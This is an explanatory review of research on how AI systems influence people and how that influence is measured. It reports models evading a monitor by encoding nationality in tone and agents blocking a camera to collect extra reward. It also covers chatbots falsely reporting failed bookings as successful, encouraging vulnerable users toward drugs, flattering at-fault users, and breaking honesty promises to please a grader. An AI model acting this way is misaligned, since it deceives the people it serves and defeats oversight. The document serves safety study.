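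In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any discussion of nationality missed this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the decisions changed. A model trained with MONA did not learn to do this, because a better decision in the second step did not increase its reward for the first.

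In a variation on this experiment, the team scored each rewritten application by the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The short-sighted model then learned to steer the frozen model through the tone of its text, and nationality affected the decisions again. A designer using the graph test would expect this, because a path now ran from the text through the other model's decision to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether an action seems good to the overseer, and never on what happens next.

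Under MONA, the agent still has an incentive to make a human overseer think that an action will turn out well, and MONA doesn't prevent a model from telling people what they want to hear in a single reply. MONA removes the incentive for longer schemes, but the paper warns that this does not guarantee that the learned policy avoids them. MONA can also make an agent less capable, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. The team did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because it judged that their risks were still limited.

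Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested MONA with an imperfect overseer. The agent should push one box into a hole in a small grid, but it can cheat by blocking a camera to collect the reward twice. In the original team's published data, agents given ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with a trained classifier, as a real developer would have to. The best version still never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned so little.

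### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A more radical proposal is to build a system that predicts what people will do but has no goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a design called Scientist AI. It answers questions with probabilities, including questions about how an action would affect people. Its training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that no step rewards or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have after release. This rules out even choosing between two versions by which made fewer errors in use, because that could favour a version that made people more predictable.

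The design also changes the training data. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and Bengio and colleagues argue that this may give them human drives. The new data would record most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the predictor learns to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. According to *AI Safety* (2026), this combination should leave the predictor with no incentive to manipulate people or conceal information from them.

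The safety argument rests on an inequality:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training could multiply that share by accident. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. This bound follows from the paper's definitions, but a real system's safety depends on the values of R and C, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. They have not yet specified an algorithm for preparing the data.

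A predictor without motives could still change what people do. Suppose depositors stay calm if it publishes a 5% chance that their bank will fail, but rush to withdraw their money if it publishes 90%, and each forecast is correct given the reaction it causes. Choosing between the forecasts then requires a criterion other than accuracy. In Scientist AI, separate software makes this choice using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as which forecast is safer. The designers of that software would be choosing how depositors behave, and they would need a rule for doing so.

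The paper's guarantee covers only the predictor, not agents built on top of it. A purchasing program, for example, could use the predictor to find the message most likely to make a supplier cut its price, and then send that message. The program would have a motive to change the supplier's behaviour even though the predictor had none. The paper leaves the safety of such agents to other work.

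## How can one measure whether an AI changed what someone did?

An assistant can change people's behaviour without having a motive to, so anyone who wants to limit its influence has to measure that influence directly. The first step is to choose a baseline.

### Four baselines for one answer

Suppose customers ask a shopping assistant whether a blender can crush ice. The assistant says it can and recommends buying it, and 50% of them do. The shop then runs trials in which other customers with the same question get something other than this reply.

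| What customers get instead | Share who buy | Apparent effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 40% | +10 points |
| A neutral answer ("yes", with the specifications) | 45% | +5 points |
| The answer of an earlier version that auditors approved | 55% | −5 points |
| No assistant, so they read reviews | 50% | None |

Measured against different baselines, the assistant pushes people strongly, pushes them mildly, holds them back or has no effect, and each result is correct for its baseline.

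Refusing to answer also affects customers, so silence is not a neutral baseline. Some may take a blank screen to mean that the blender can't crush ice, which is why fewer people buy after no reply than when there is no assistant at all. If silence is the baseline, every purchase that results from telling people the truth also counts as one the assistant caused.

A neutral answer avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. The choice of facts and their order can both affect sales. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, even the chatbot that described the books neutrally listed the sponsored ones first.

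A trusted reference policy, such as the approved earlier version, is easier to define because testers can put the same questions to both versions. But this comparison can't detect faults the two versions share. If both oversell blenders equally, the measured influence is zero.

The remaining baseline is what people would have done if the system had not existed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a version of it for recommenders that change users' tastes. Tastes also change without a recommender, so the team wanted to separate the recommender's influence from what it called "natural preference shifts", ideally the changes that would occur if users could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can observe such users, so the team used a recommender that picks items at random as a stand-in.

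In their simulation, the team trained a recommender to maximise long-term engagement and valued its items by three sets of user tastes. The items scored 7.49 by the tastes users had while using the recommender, −0.08 by the tastes they started with, and −1.09 by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The recommender had succeeded largely by changing what users liked. When the team also rewarded it for serving the second and third sets of tastes, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57, in the same order.

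Carroll and colleagues call it crude to use people's original tastes as the standard, because a recommender judged only by that standard would act to keep their tastes from changing. Under the random recommender, simulated users' tastes drifted in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them, so a system that kept tastes unchanged would have registered as an influence. A random list of products is also an unrealistic comparison for a shopping assistant, because a real customer without one would ask a friend or another company's assistant. The team also accepts that its method will penalise some harmless systems, since no list of safe changes is complete.

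The right baseline depends on the complaint. If customers say the assistant became pushier after an update, the obvious baseline is the earlier version. If they say the shop should never have installed it, the baseline is having no assistant. If a rule doesn't name its baseline, each side can pick the one that suits it.

### From a trial to a single customer

Once the drafter has chosen a baseline, a randomised trial can measure the average effect. In the example shop, 50% of customers buy if the assistant recommends the product and 40% buy if it stays silent. Suppose a trial has measured both rates exactly, and a customer who bought after a recommendation complains that she would not have bought without it. How likely is she to be right?

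*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) calls this the probability of necessity. For the shop, the trial shows only that this probability is between 20% and 100%.

Each customer in the trial either gets a recommendation or doesn't, so nobody sees how the same person would have responded to the alternative. There can be four types of customer, and very different mixtures of them produce the same two rates.

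| Type of customer, per 100 | If recommendations deter nobody | If they deter as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Buys only with a recommendation | 10 | 50 |
| Buys only without one | 0 | 40 |
| Buys either way | 40 | 0 |
| Never buys | 50 | 10 |

In both columns, 50 customers buy with a recommendation and 40 buy without one. But in the left column only 10 of the 50 buyers needed the recommendation, and in the right column all 50 did. If p₁ is the purchase rate with a recommendation and p₀ the rate without one, the general formula for a randomised trial is

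max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

For the shop, the lower bound is 0.1/0.5 = 20% and the upper bound is 0.5/0.5 = 100%. Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are as narrow as the data allow, so a larger trial would not narrow them further.

If we assume that a recommendation never deters anybody, the figure must be 20%, because only the left column remains. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention", and its technical name is monotonicity. Tian and Pearl offer a partial check based on the purchase rate in ordinary use, which must lie between the two trial rates if the assumption holds. The shop passes, with an ordinary rate of 45%. It would also pass if recommendations put some customers off, so the check can refute the assumption but can't confirm it.

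### Narrowing the range

Other data can help without that assumption. In ordinary use, the shop logged 2,000 visits. The assistant made a recommendation in 1,000 of them, and 740 of those ended in a purchase. The trial implies that if the assistant had always stayed silent, 60% of all visits, or 1,200, would have ended without a purchase. Of the visits without a recommendation, 840 ended that way, so the other 360 must be among the visits with a recommendation. Only 260 of those 1,000 visits ended without a purchase, so at least 100 and at most 360 of the 740 buyers would not have bought if the assistant had stayed silent.

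Knowing when the sale was on narrows the range further, because few customers were undecided during it. Analysing the sale and non-sale periods separately lowers the maximum from 360 to 290.

| Evidence | Buyers in question | Share who would not have bought otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Those in the trial who saw a recommendation | 20–100% |
| Trial, with sale and non-sale visits analysed separately | The same | 20–50% |
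| Trial and ordinary log | Those in ordinary use who saw a recommendation | 14–49% |
| Trial and ordinary log, with sale and non-sale visits analysed separately | The same | 14–39% |

Shops rarely have enough data on every kind of customer to do this. *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes predicting the bounds for small groups from those for groups with plenty of data. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with several levels, which would suit a complaint that a customer bought a more expensive blender than she otherwise would have.

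### What this means for "would not have otherwise"

Under the EU's AI Act, it matters whether a technique caused people to take a decision that they "would not have otherwise taken". If a court required proof of this for one person, the shop could use the trial to argue that four in five buyers would have bought anyway, and the customer's lawyer could use it to argue that every buyer was swayed. The trial couldn't settle which was right, so whichever side had to prove its case on the balance of probabilities would lose.

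A large enough effect can show that an AI probably changed a given person's choice. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury. If it did, and the groups are comparable, more than half of the injuries among exposed people would not have happened without it. In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to the persuasive chatbot, compared with 26.8% for the neutral one. Ignoring sampling error, at least 56% of those who chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot would not have done so with the neutral one. For the chatbot that hid its intent, which persuaded 40.7%, the minimum is only 34%, so a court that required a doubled rate would not find that this chatbot caused a given person's choice.

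The doubling test is conservative, because an effect too small to pass it may still have changed most people's decisions. Even an average effect of zero shows little about individuals. If 40% of customers buy with a recommendation and 40% buy without one, the assistant may have influenced nobody, or it may have persuaded every buyer while deterring the same number of others who would have bought.

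A drafter who wants to rely on trials could instead forbid an assistant to raise the share of people who buy by more than a stated amount. That rule would be much easier to enforce, but it would not settle whether the assistant changed a particular customer's decision, and it would not cover an assistant that led some people to buy and an equal number not to.

### Steering people's money, votes and health

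In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both the techniques an AI used and their effects. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal and told to use manipulative techniques. Another third talked to it when it had the hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read cards with arguments for the same side.

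The AI had its greatest effect on investments. Among people who initially preferred the other fund, 65% switched to the promoted fund after talking to the manipulative version, 62% after talking to the version told not to deceive, and 35% after reading the cards. Participants could also stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, and 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative version did, compared with 52% of card readers. By Tian and Pearl's formula, between 16% and 77% of the people who staked money after talking to the manipulative version would not have done so if they had read the cards instead.

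The choice of baseline affected these results. On health, 50% of people who already leaned towards a supplement moved much further towards it after talking to the version told not to deceive, compared with 58% after reading the cards. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the health cards resembled customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so the lower figure doesn't show that the AI put people off. A comparison with no information might have shown a positive effect.

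In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the other version's, but the two versions changed people's views by similar amounts. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes, possibly because they annoyed people or because the AI used them when it was already failing to persuade. If they annoyed people, the assumption that persuasion never deters anyone is wrong here.

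### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text to a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Compared with the control group, participants who talked to a persuasive AI moved about 13 points towards the proposal. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, and untrained members of the public moved them 4.7.

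The AI's effect is therefore 13 points compared with no political conversation, but under 5 compared with a conversation with a champion debater. Hackenburg and colleagues say the net effect on society depends on what AI persuasion displaces, and nobody has measured that yet.

The AI also changed how much people gave to charity. Participants in another experiment could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 7 pence, and the AI raised it by 21 pence.

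Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers limited its messages to a debater's length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 to 12 per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. So a large persuasive effect is not evidence that the AI informed people well.

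The results also depend on when the researchers measured them. When they surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later. A regulator should therefore measure at once if it cares about impulse purchases, but should not rely on a survey taken minutes after a conversation to judge the effect on a vote months later.

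Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) used ordinary campaign advertisements as another baseline in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In experiments with 19,145 people, the seven models they tested were more persuasive overall than the advertisements. This baseline is useful for judging whether AI adds to the persuasion that voters already face.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

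All of these experiments placed people in a conversation about the topic, but an assistant in everyday use has to wait for a chance to raise it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to study that situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After 3,160 people had used it for four weeks, the researchers secretly told it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally. Other users kept the unmodified chatbot, which served as a reference policy, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

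Eight weeks of hidden argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer, three-question scale, the hidden argument had a small but detectable effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that 40% of users in the hidden-argument group never saw the topic mentioned. To estimate the effect on people who encountered the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share of users who had at least one such conversation. The result was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. This calculation needs its own "no prevention" assumption, that the secret instruction never stopped anyone from having such a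 conversation. It also assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through those conversations.

The hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words that mentioned the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a user might have seen a hidden argument weeks before the survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues warn against treating that figure as causal, because users' own behaviour determined who was in the group.

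The 1-point and 21-point figures measure different effects. The lower figure estimates the effect of a secret instruction on all users over two months, including those who never discussed the subject. The higher figure measures the effect a chatbot can have on someone who discusses it. A company could cite the lower figure as evidence that its assistant is harmless, even if the assistant strongly influenced the few users who asked it about politics.

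### Scoring influence automatically

Experiments with thousands of people are slow, and they don't suit two programs that exchange messages all day. Researchers have therefore looked for formulas that compute one agent's influence from data. A common choice is conditional mutual information, which measures how much an agent's action tells an observer about what happens next, given the situation. Seitzer and colleagues used it for their robot arm. In situation s, the influence is

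the average over actions a of KL( P(next state | s, a) ‖ P(next state | s) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The formula compares what happens after each action with what happens on average over all actions. If the action makes no difference, the result is zero.

Suppose the assistant in the example shop randomly either recommends the product or stays silent. The score is 0.010 bits during a sale and 0.014 bits outside one. Both scores are tiny, since a bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The recommendation raises the chance of a purchase by 10 percentage points in both situations, but the score is higher outside a sale because the same change is more informative when purchases are rare.

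The random choice of actions is essential. An analyst who applied the formula to the shop's ordinary log and ignored the sale would get 0.26 bits, nearly all of it due to correlation. If the assistant recommended the product on every visit, the score would be zero however many purchases the recommendations caused, because an action that never varies carries no information. Seitzer and colleagues avoid both problems by including the whole situation in the calculation and averaging over random actions.

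This worked well for a simulated robot arm. It is much harder to do for an assistant, because the analyst would need to predict how a customer would respond to every message the assistant might send. Averaging over random actions also makes random behaviour the baseline, as Carroll and colleagues' random recommender did, and random messages are a strange baseline for a conversation.

Related measures have similar limits. Transfer entropy measures how much one agent's past behaviour helps to predict another's next move, beyond what the other agent's own past already predicts. If a purchasing program and a supplier's program both react to the same market news, and the purchasing program reacts faster, its messages will help to predict the supplier's prices even if the supplier's program ignores them. Empowerment is the greatest influence an agent could have through its choice of actions, so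 it does not measure the influence the agent actually had.

These formulas also leave out most of what matters to a rule on influence. The score is the same whether recommendations lower sales from 50% to 40% or raise them from 40% to 50%. A lie and an accurate warning get the same score if they change behaviour equally. Like the but-for test for the robot arm, the score doesn't show which message changed the customer's mind.

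Another kind of software searches conversations for manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. The researchers recorded each person's belief before and after, then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people. An auditor can use such software to search transcripts for forbidden techniques, but still needs an experiment to measure how far those techniques changed people's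 behaviour.

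## Where do these tests fail for a policy learned in training?

Most tests for forbidden influence require knowing an AI system's reward, its beliefs about the effects of its actions, and what else it could have said. With a language model, a developer usually knows only the reward. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well, but doesn't produce a list of the model's beliefs or reasons. Knowing the reward is also of limited help, because training can favour kinds of influence the developer never meant to reward.

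### Influence that nobody asked for

Suppose a developer rewards a recommender for predicting which articles people will click on. The recommender can score better by learning people's tastes, or by changing those tastes to make them easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it. They showed that a different training method can lead the system to act on a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same.

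One of their tests is a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperating is therefore like influencing a user now to earn more later. The researchers rewarded each agent only for the present round, and with ordinary training the agents almost always defected, as intended.

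The team then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5, so the copying favoured cooperators. In large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, although no agent's own training rewarded it for looking ahead. A company that tries several versions of a shopping assistant and keeps whichever sells most selects in a similar way, even if it trained each version only to answer accurately.

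Cooperation sometimes emerged without any copying. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. It seldom changed its move, so it mostly received the reward for cooperating after cooperating (0) or for defecting after defecting (−0.5). Its estimates therefore reflected a correlation rather than the effect of its actions, much as an analyst's would if they read only the bottom row of the example shop's table.

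*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports unwanted influence in a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without being told to manipulate anyone. In one setting it tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model told them about it, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

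In another setting, users described temptations such as taking drugs, and some of them gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. An auditor who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. A trial could also miss the problem, because if the encouragement made half of the vulnerable users do something they otherwise would not have done, the average effect across all users would be 1 percentage point.

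The model could target these users because it could identify them from their messages. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model can't easily tell users apart. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in conversations with simulated users whose emotional reactions determined its reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong.

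The team then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged half the posters at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong, without naming any fault of theirs. Training raised this rate by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users, and left it unchanged when there were none.

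The increase was nearly as large for posters who asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong (11 points, versus 13 for those who made no request). Rewards from people who wanted reassurance had changed how the model answered people who asked for the opposite. The model still distinguished between the two groups of posters at least as well as before, but it was more likely to clear everyone. When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model instead targeted users who wanted validation, clearing at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault.

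Both teams used simulated users, and neither measured whether the answers changed what real people did. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of models that compete for simulated audiences, suggests that real users might do better than simulated ones, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims. That would help against a false booking, which a traveller eventually discovers, but probably less against flattery. Zhang and colleagues also tested six released models that other developers had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six cleared them more often than the models they were built from did. Those comparisons can't isolate the cause, because the models also differed in their data and training methods.

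The EU's AI Act can cover manipulation that a system learned without anyone intending it, but somebody has to find the manipulation first.

### Motives without a visible causal model

A rule about motive requires evidence of why the assistant acted. Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, what an agent intends depends on its causal model of the world. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend this death, because in his model of the world the pedestrian and his uncle were different people.

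It is much harder to find out how a neural network pictures the world. Suppose a developer rewards a customer-service assistant for short conversations, and it learns that mentioning a long refund process ends them quickly. An investigator would naturally draw this diagram:

```
Message  ->  Customer gives up refund  ->  Short conversation
```

The learned policy may contain nothing that corresponds to the middle step. It may produce certain phrases only because high scores followed them in training. In that case, by this definition, the assistant did not intend customers to give up their refunds, even if many did.

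In the behavioural test, an investigator guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system's behaviour changes. The test does not require looking inside the system, but it works only if the investigator's causal model matches the system's own. Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4's causal model matched closely enough, because GPT-4 adapted well to many kinds of task. They cite a result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, which implies that an agent that adapts nearly optimally to changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

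The result helps less with an agent that adapts badly, such as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. An assistant could likewise handle ordinary customers well but respond strangely to an unusual situation that an investigator creates.

A full test would also take very long. An agent may have several reasons for acting, so the investigator has to try guaranteeing different combinations of outcomes. Twenty yes-or-no outcomes have more than a million combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible.

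An investigator who instead reads the model's reasoning gets only weak evidence of a good motive if training shapes the model's explanations as well as its advice. Williams and colleagues gave their models a private scratchpad and found that the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning).

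### Pleasing the grader

During training, a program called a grader often scores a model's answers. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These two policies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They took checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each further on invented documents. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The documents for the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise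 of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards task completion | Broke it when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A model that valued the promise for its own sake should have behaved much the same in both conditions.

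The team also tested the models on harmless matters of coding style. As training went on, the models sided more often with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved. None of these results come from the finished o3, which had safety training. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint.

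The experiment points to a risk in trying to train away a motive. Suppose a developer wants an assistant with no motive to sell, and has a grader mark down sales talk. An assistant that is indifferent to sales would get full marks, but so would one that avoids sales talk only because it expects the grader to dislike it. The second assistant might start selling if it came to believe that the grader's preferences had changed.

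The behavioural test can also miss a motive to score well with the grader. Suppose an assistant urges customers to buy because its grader rewards enthusiastic pitches, whatever the customers do. If an investigator guarantees that a customer will buy, the assistant will still urge her to. Under the test, it therefore did not intend the purchase, even though its pitch may have persuaded many other customers.

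Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a model may recognise that a preference stated in a prompt is part of a test. In one transcript they selected, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. An investigator who used their method would partly avoid this problem, but she would have to guess which beliefs to alter and would be testing an altered copy of the assistant.

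### One answer, many possible acts

Even if the motive doesn't matter, an investigator who asks whether an answer caused a purchase has to say what the assistant would have written instead. An assistant's action can be several hundred words, whereas a robot arm's may be a few numbers, so "the same answer without the influence" could mean the answer with one sentence deleted, a neutral rewrite, or a fresh answer from the same model, which picks its words partly at random.

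Sometimes no such answer exists. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, after a change in training, the booking assistant learned to try to talk users out of a booking it could not make by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. If an investigator removed the influence from that question, nothing useful would remain. Yet the same question would be good advice if a storm were coming.

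Even when a message has clear parts, the verdict can depend on how the investigator groups them. Suppose a lender's assistant sends a customer a message that gives the true interest rate, compliments her judgement and falsely claims that the offer ends tonight. Any two of these are enough to persuade her, and she signs. The table applies Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause.

| Variables in the model | Verdict on the false deadline |
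|---|---|
| The whole message | The message is a cause; there is no separate verdict on the deadline |
| Rate, compliment, deadline | Part of a cause, and so is the true interest rate |
| Rate, "pressure" (compliment and deadline) | The pressure is a cause and the rate is not |
| "Advice" (rate and compliment), deadline | Neither a cause nor part of one |

In the last row, removing the deadline leaves two parts, so she still signs. Removing the "advice" leaves only one part, so she doesn't sign, and the advice alone is the cause. The text and the customer are the same in every row. The lender would prefer the last model, and Halpern's definition allows it.

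A drafter could reduce this problem by requiring a separate variable for every statement in the message, true or false, as in the second row. The deadline would then be part of a cause. But this requirement would not help with tone, emphasis or the order of facts, because these are not separate statements.

The choice of variable affects statistical evidence too. Zhang and colleagues scored the same replies in two ways. The first was an existing measure of validation, which mainly recorded emotional warmth and usually counted a warm reply as validating even if it also named the poster's fault. On this measure, the trained models changed by between −8 and +2 percentage points. The second was the share of at-fault posters whom the models cleared of blame, which rose by between 6 and 25 points. An auditor who measured warmth would have concluded that training did little.

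The behavioural test for intention has a similar weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as a change in the reply. When a user told GPT-4 that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues counted this as a change of policy, and so as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to seek help. One could also say that GPT-4 followed the same policy both times, recommending the most useful next step.

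Zhang and colleagues compared their models before and after training. Comparing an assistant with an earlier version of itself in this way avoids some of these disputes, because nobody has to rewrite a particular answer. But this comparison measures only an average, so it can't settle a complaint about one message.

### Can the model apply the rule itself?

A developer might skip these calculations and give the assistant a rule in words, such as "do not cause customers to buy things". The assistant would then have to judge what counts as causing. Researchers have tested language models on such judgements, but mostly on models that are now old.

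*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 stories from 20 papers on how people judge causes. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is on it, Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to, and it breaks. Twenty-five people answered yes or no to a causal question about each story. The paper classed a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% said yes, and checked how often each model's answer matched the people's.

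| Model | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (davinci-v3) | 41.3% |
| Claude (version 1) | 36.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.4% |

Answering "no" to every story would have matched people's answers 34.7% of the time, and even GPT-4 did not do much better. The models also differed from people in how much weight they gave to factors such as whether somebody had broken a rule.

Later results were better. *AC-Reason* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) combined language models with a formal theory of actual causation. On an established set of causal questions, all the models tested beat the average human rater's score of 69.6%. GPT-4 with the new method scored 75.0% on that set and 71.8% on a second test, which the team designed to examine the reasoning as well as the answer. On the second test, GPT-4 tended to use shortcuts, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct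 reasoned faithfully. A revised version, *HCR-Reasoner* (2025), uses 1,093 annotated examples. It first finds the events that the outcome depended on, then predicts which of them people would call the cause.

Models have improved greatly since then, so low scores from 2023 are no reason to think that a current assistant couldn't apply the rule. The larger difficulty is that a perfect score in *MoCa* means agreeing with most people, who tend to rate rule-breakers as more causal. An assistant that learned this habit would reason in the same circle as human auditors, because its view of whether a sales pitch caused a purchase would depend on whether it thought the pitch was forbidden.

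The tests also ask about completed stories involving other people, whereas a shopping assistant has to judge its own message before sending it, and training may have rewarded it for sending such messages. The model that became more lenient toward everyone could still tell at-fault posters from the rest, but it judged more people in both groups not at fault. An assistant could similarly be good at recognising forbidden influence and still use it.

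### Manipulation with a hidden target

Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tested 13 models in conversation, each on 1,000 scenarios about subjects such as shopping, emotional support and life planning. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30. The other nine scored significantly lower: GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. More capable models tended to score higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception.

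Yue and colleagues describe some of this manipulation as spontaneous, which is misleading because the standard prompt gave every model a hidden target, listed the user's weaknesses and told the model never to mention the target. The scoring was also strict. The judge could read the model's private notes and was instructed to count even one extra sympathetic sentence if the notes showed a purpose behind it, and not to give zeros lightly. The correlation between its scores and those of human annotators was only 0.46. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how models differ when a company gives them a hidden target than of how often they manipulate people unprompted.

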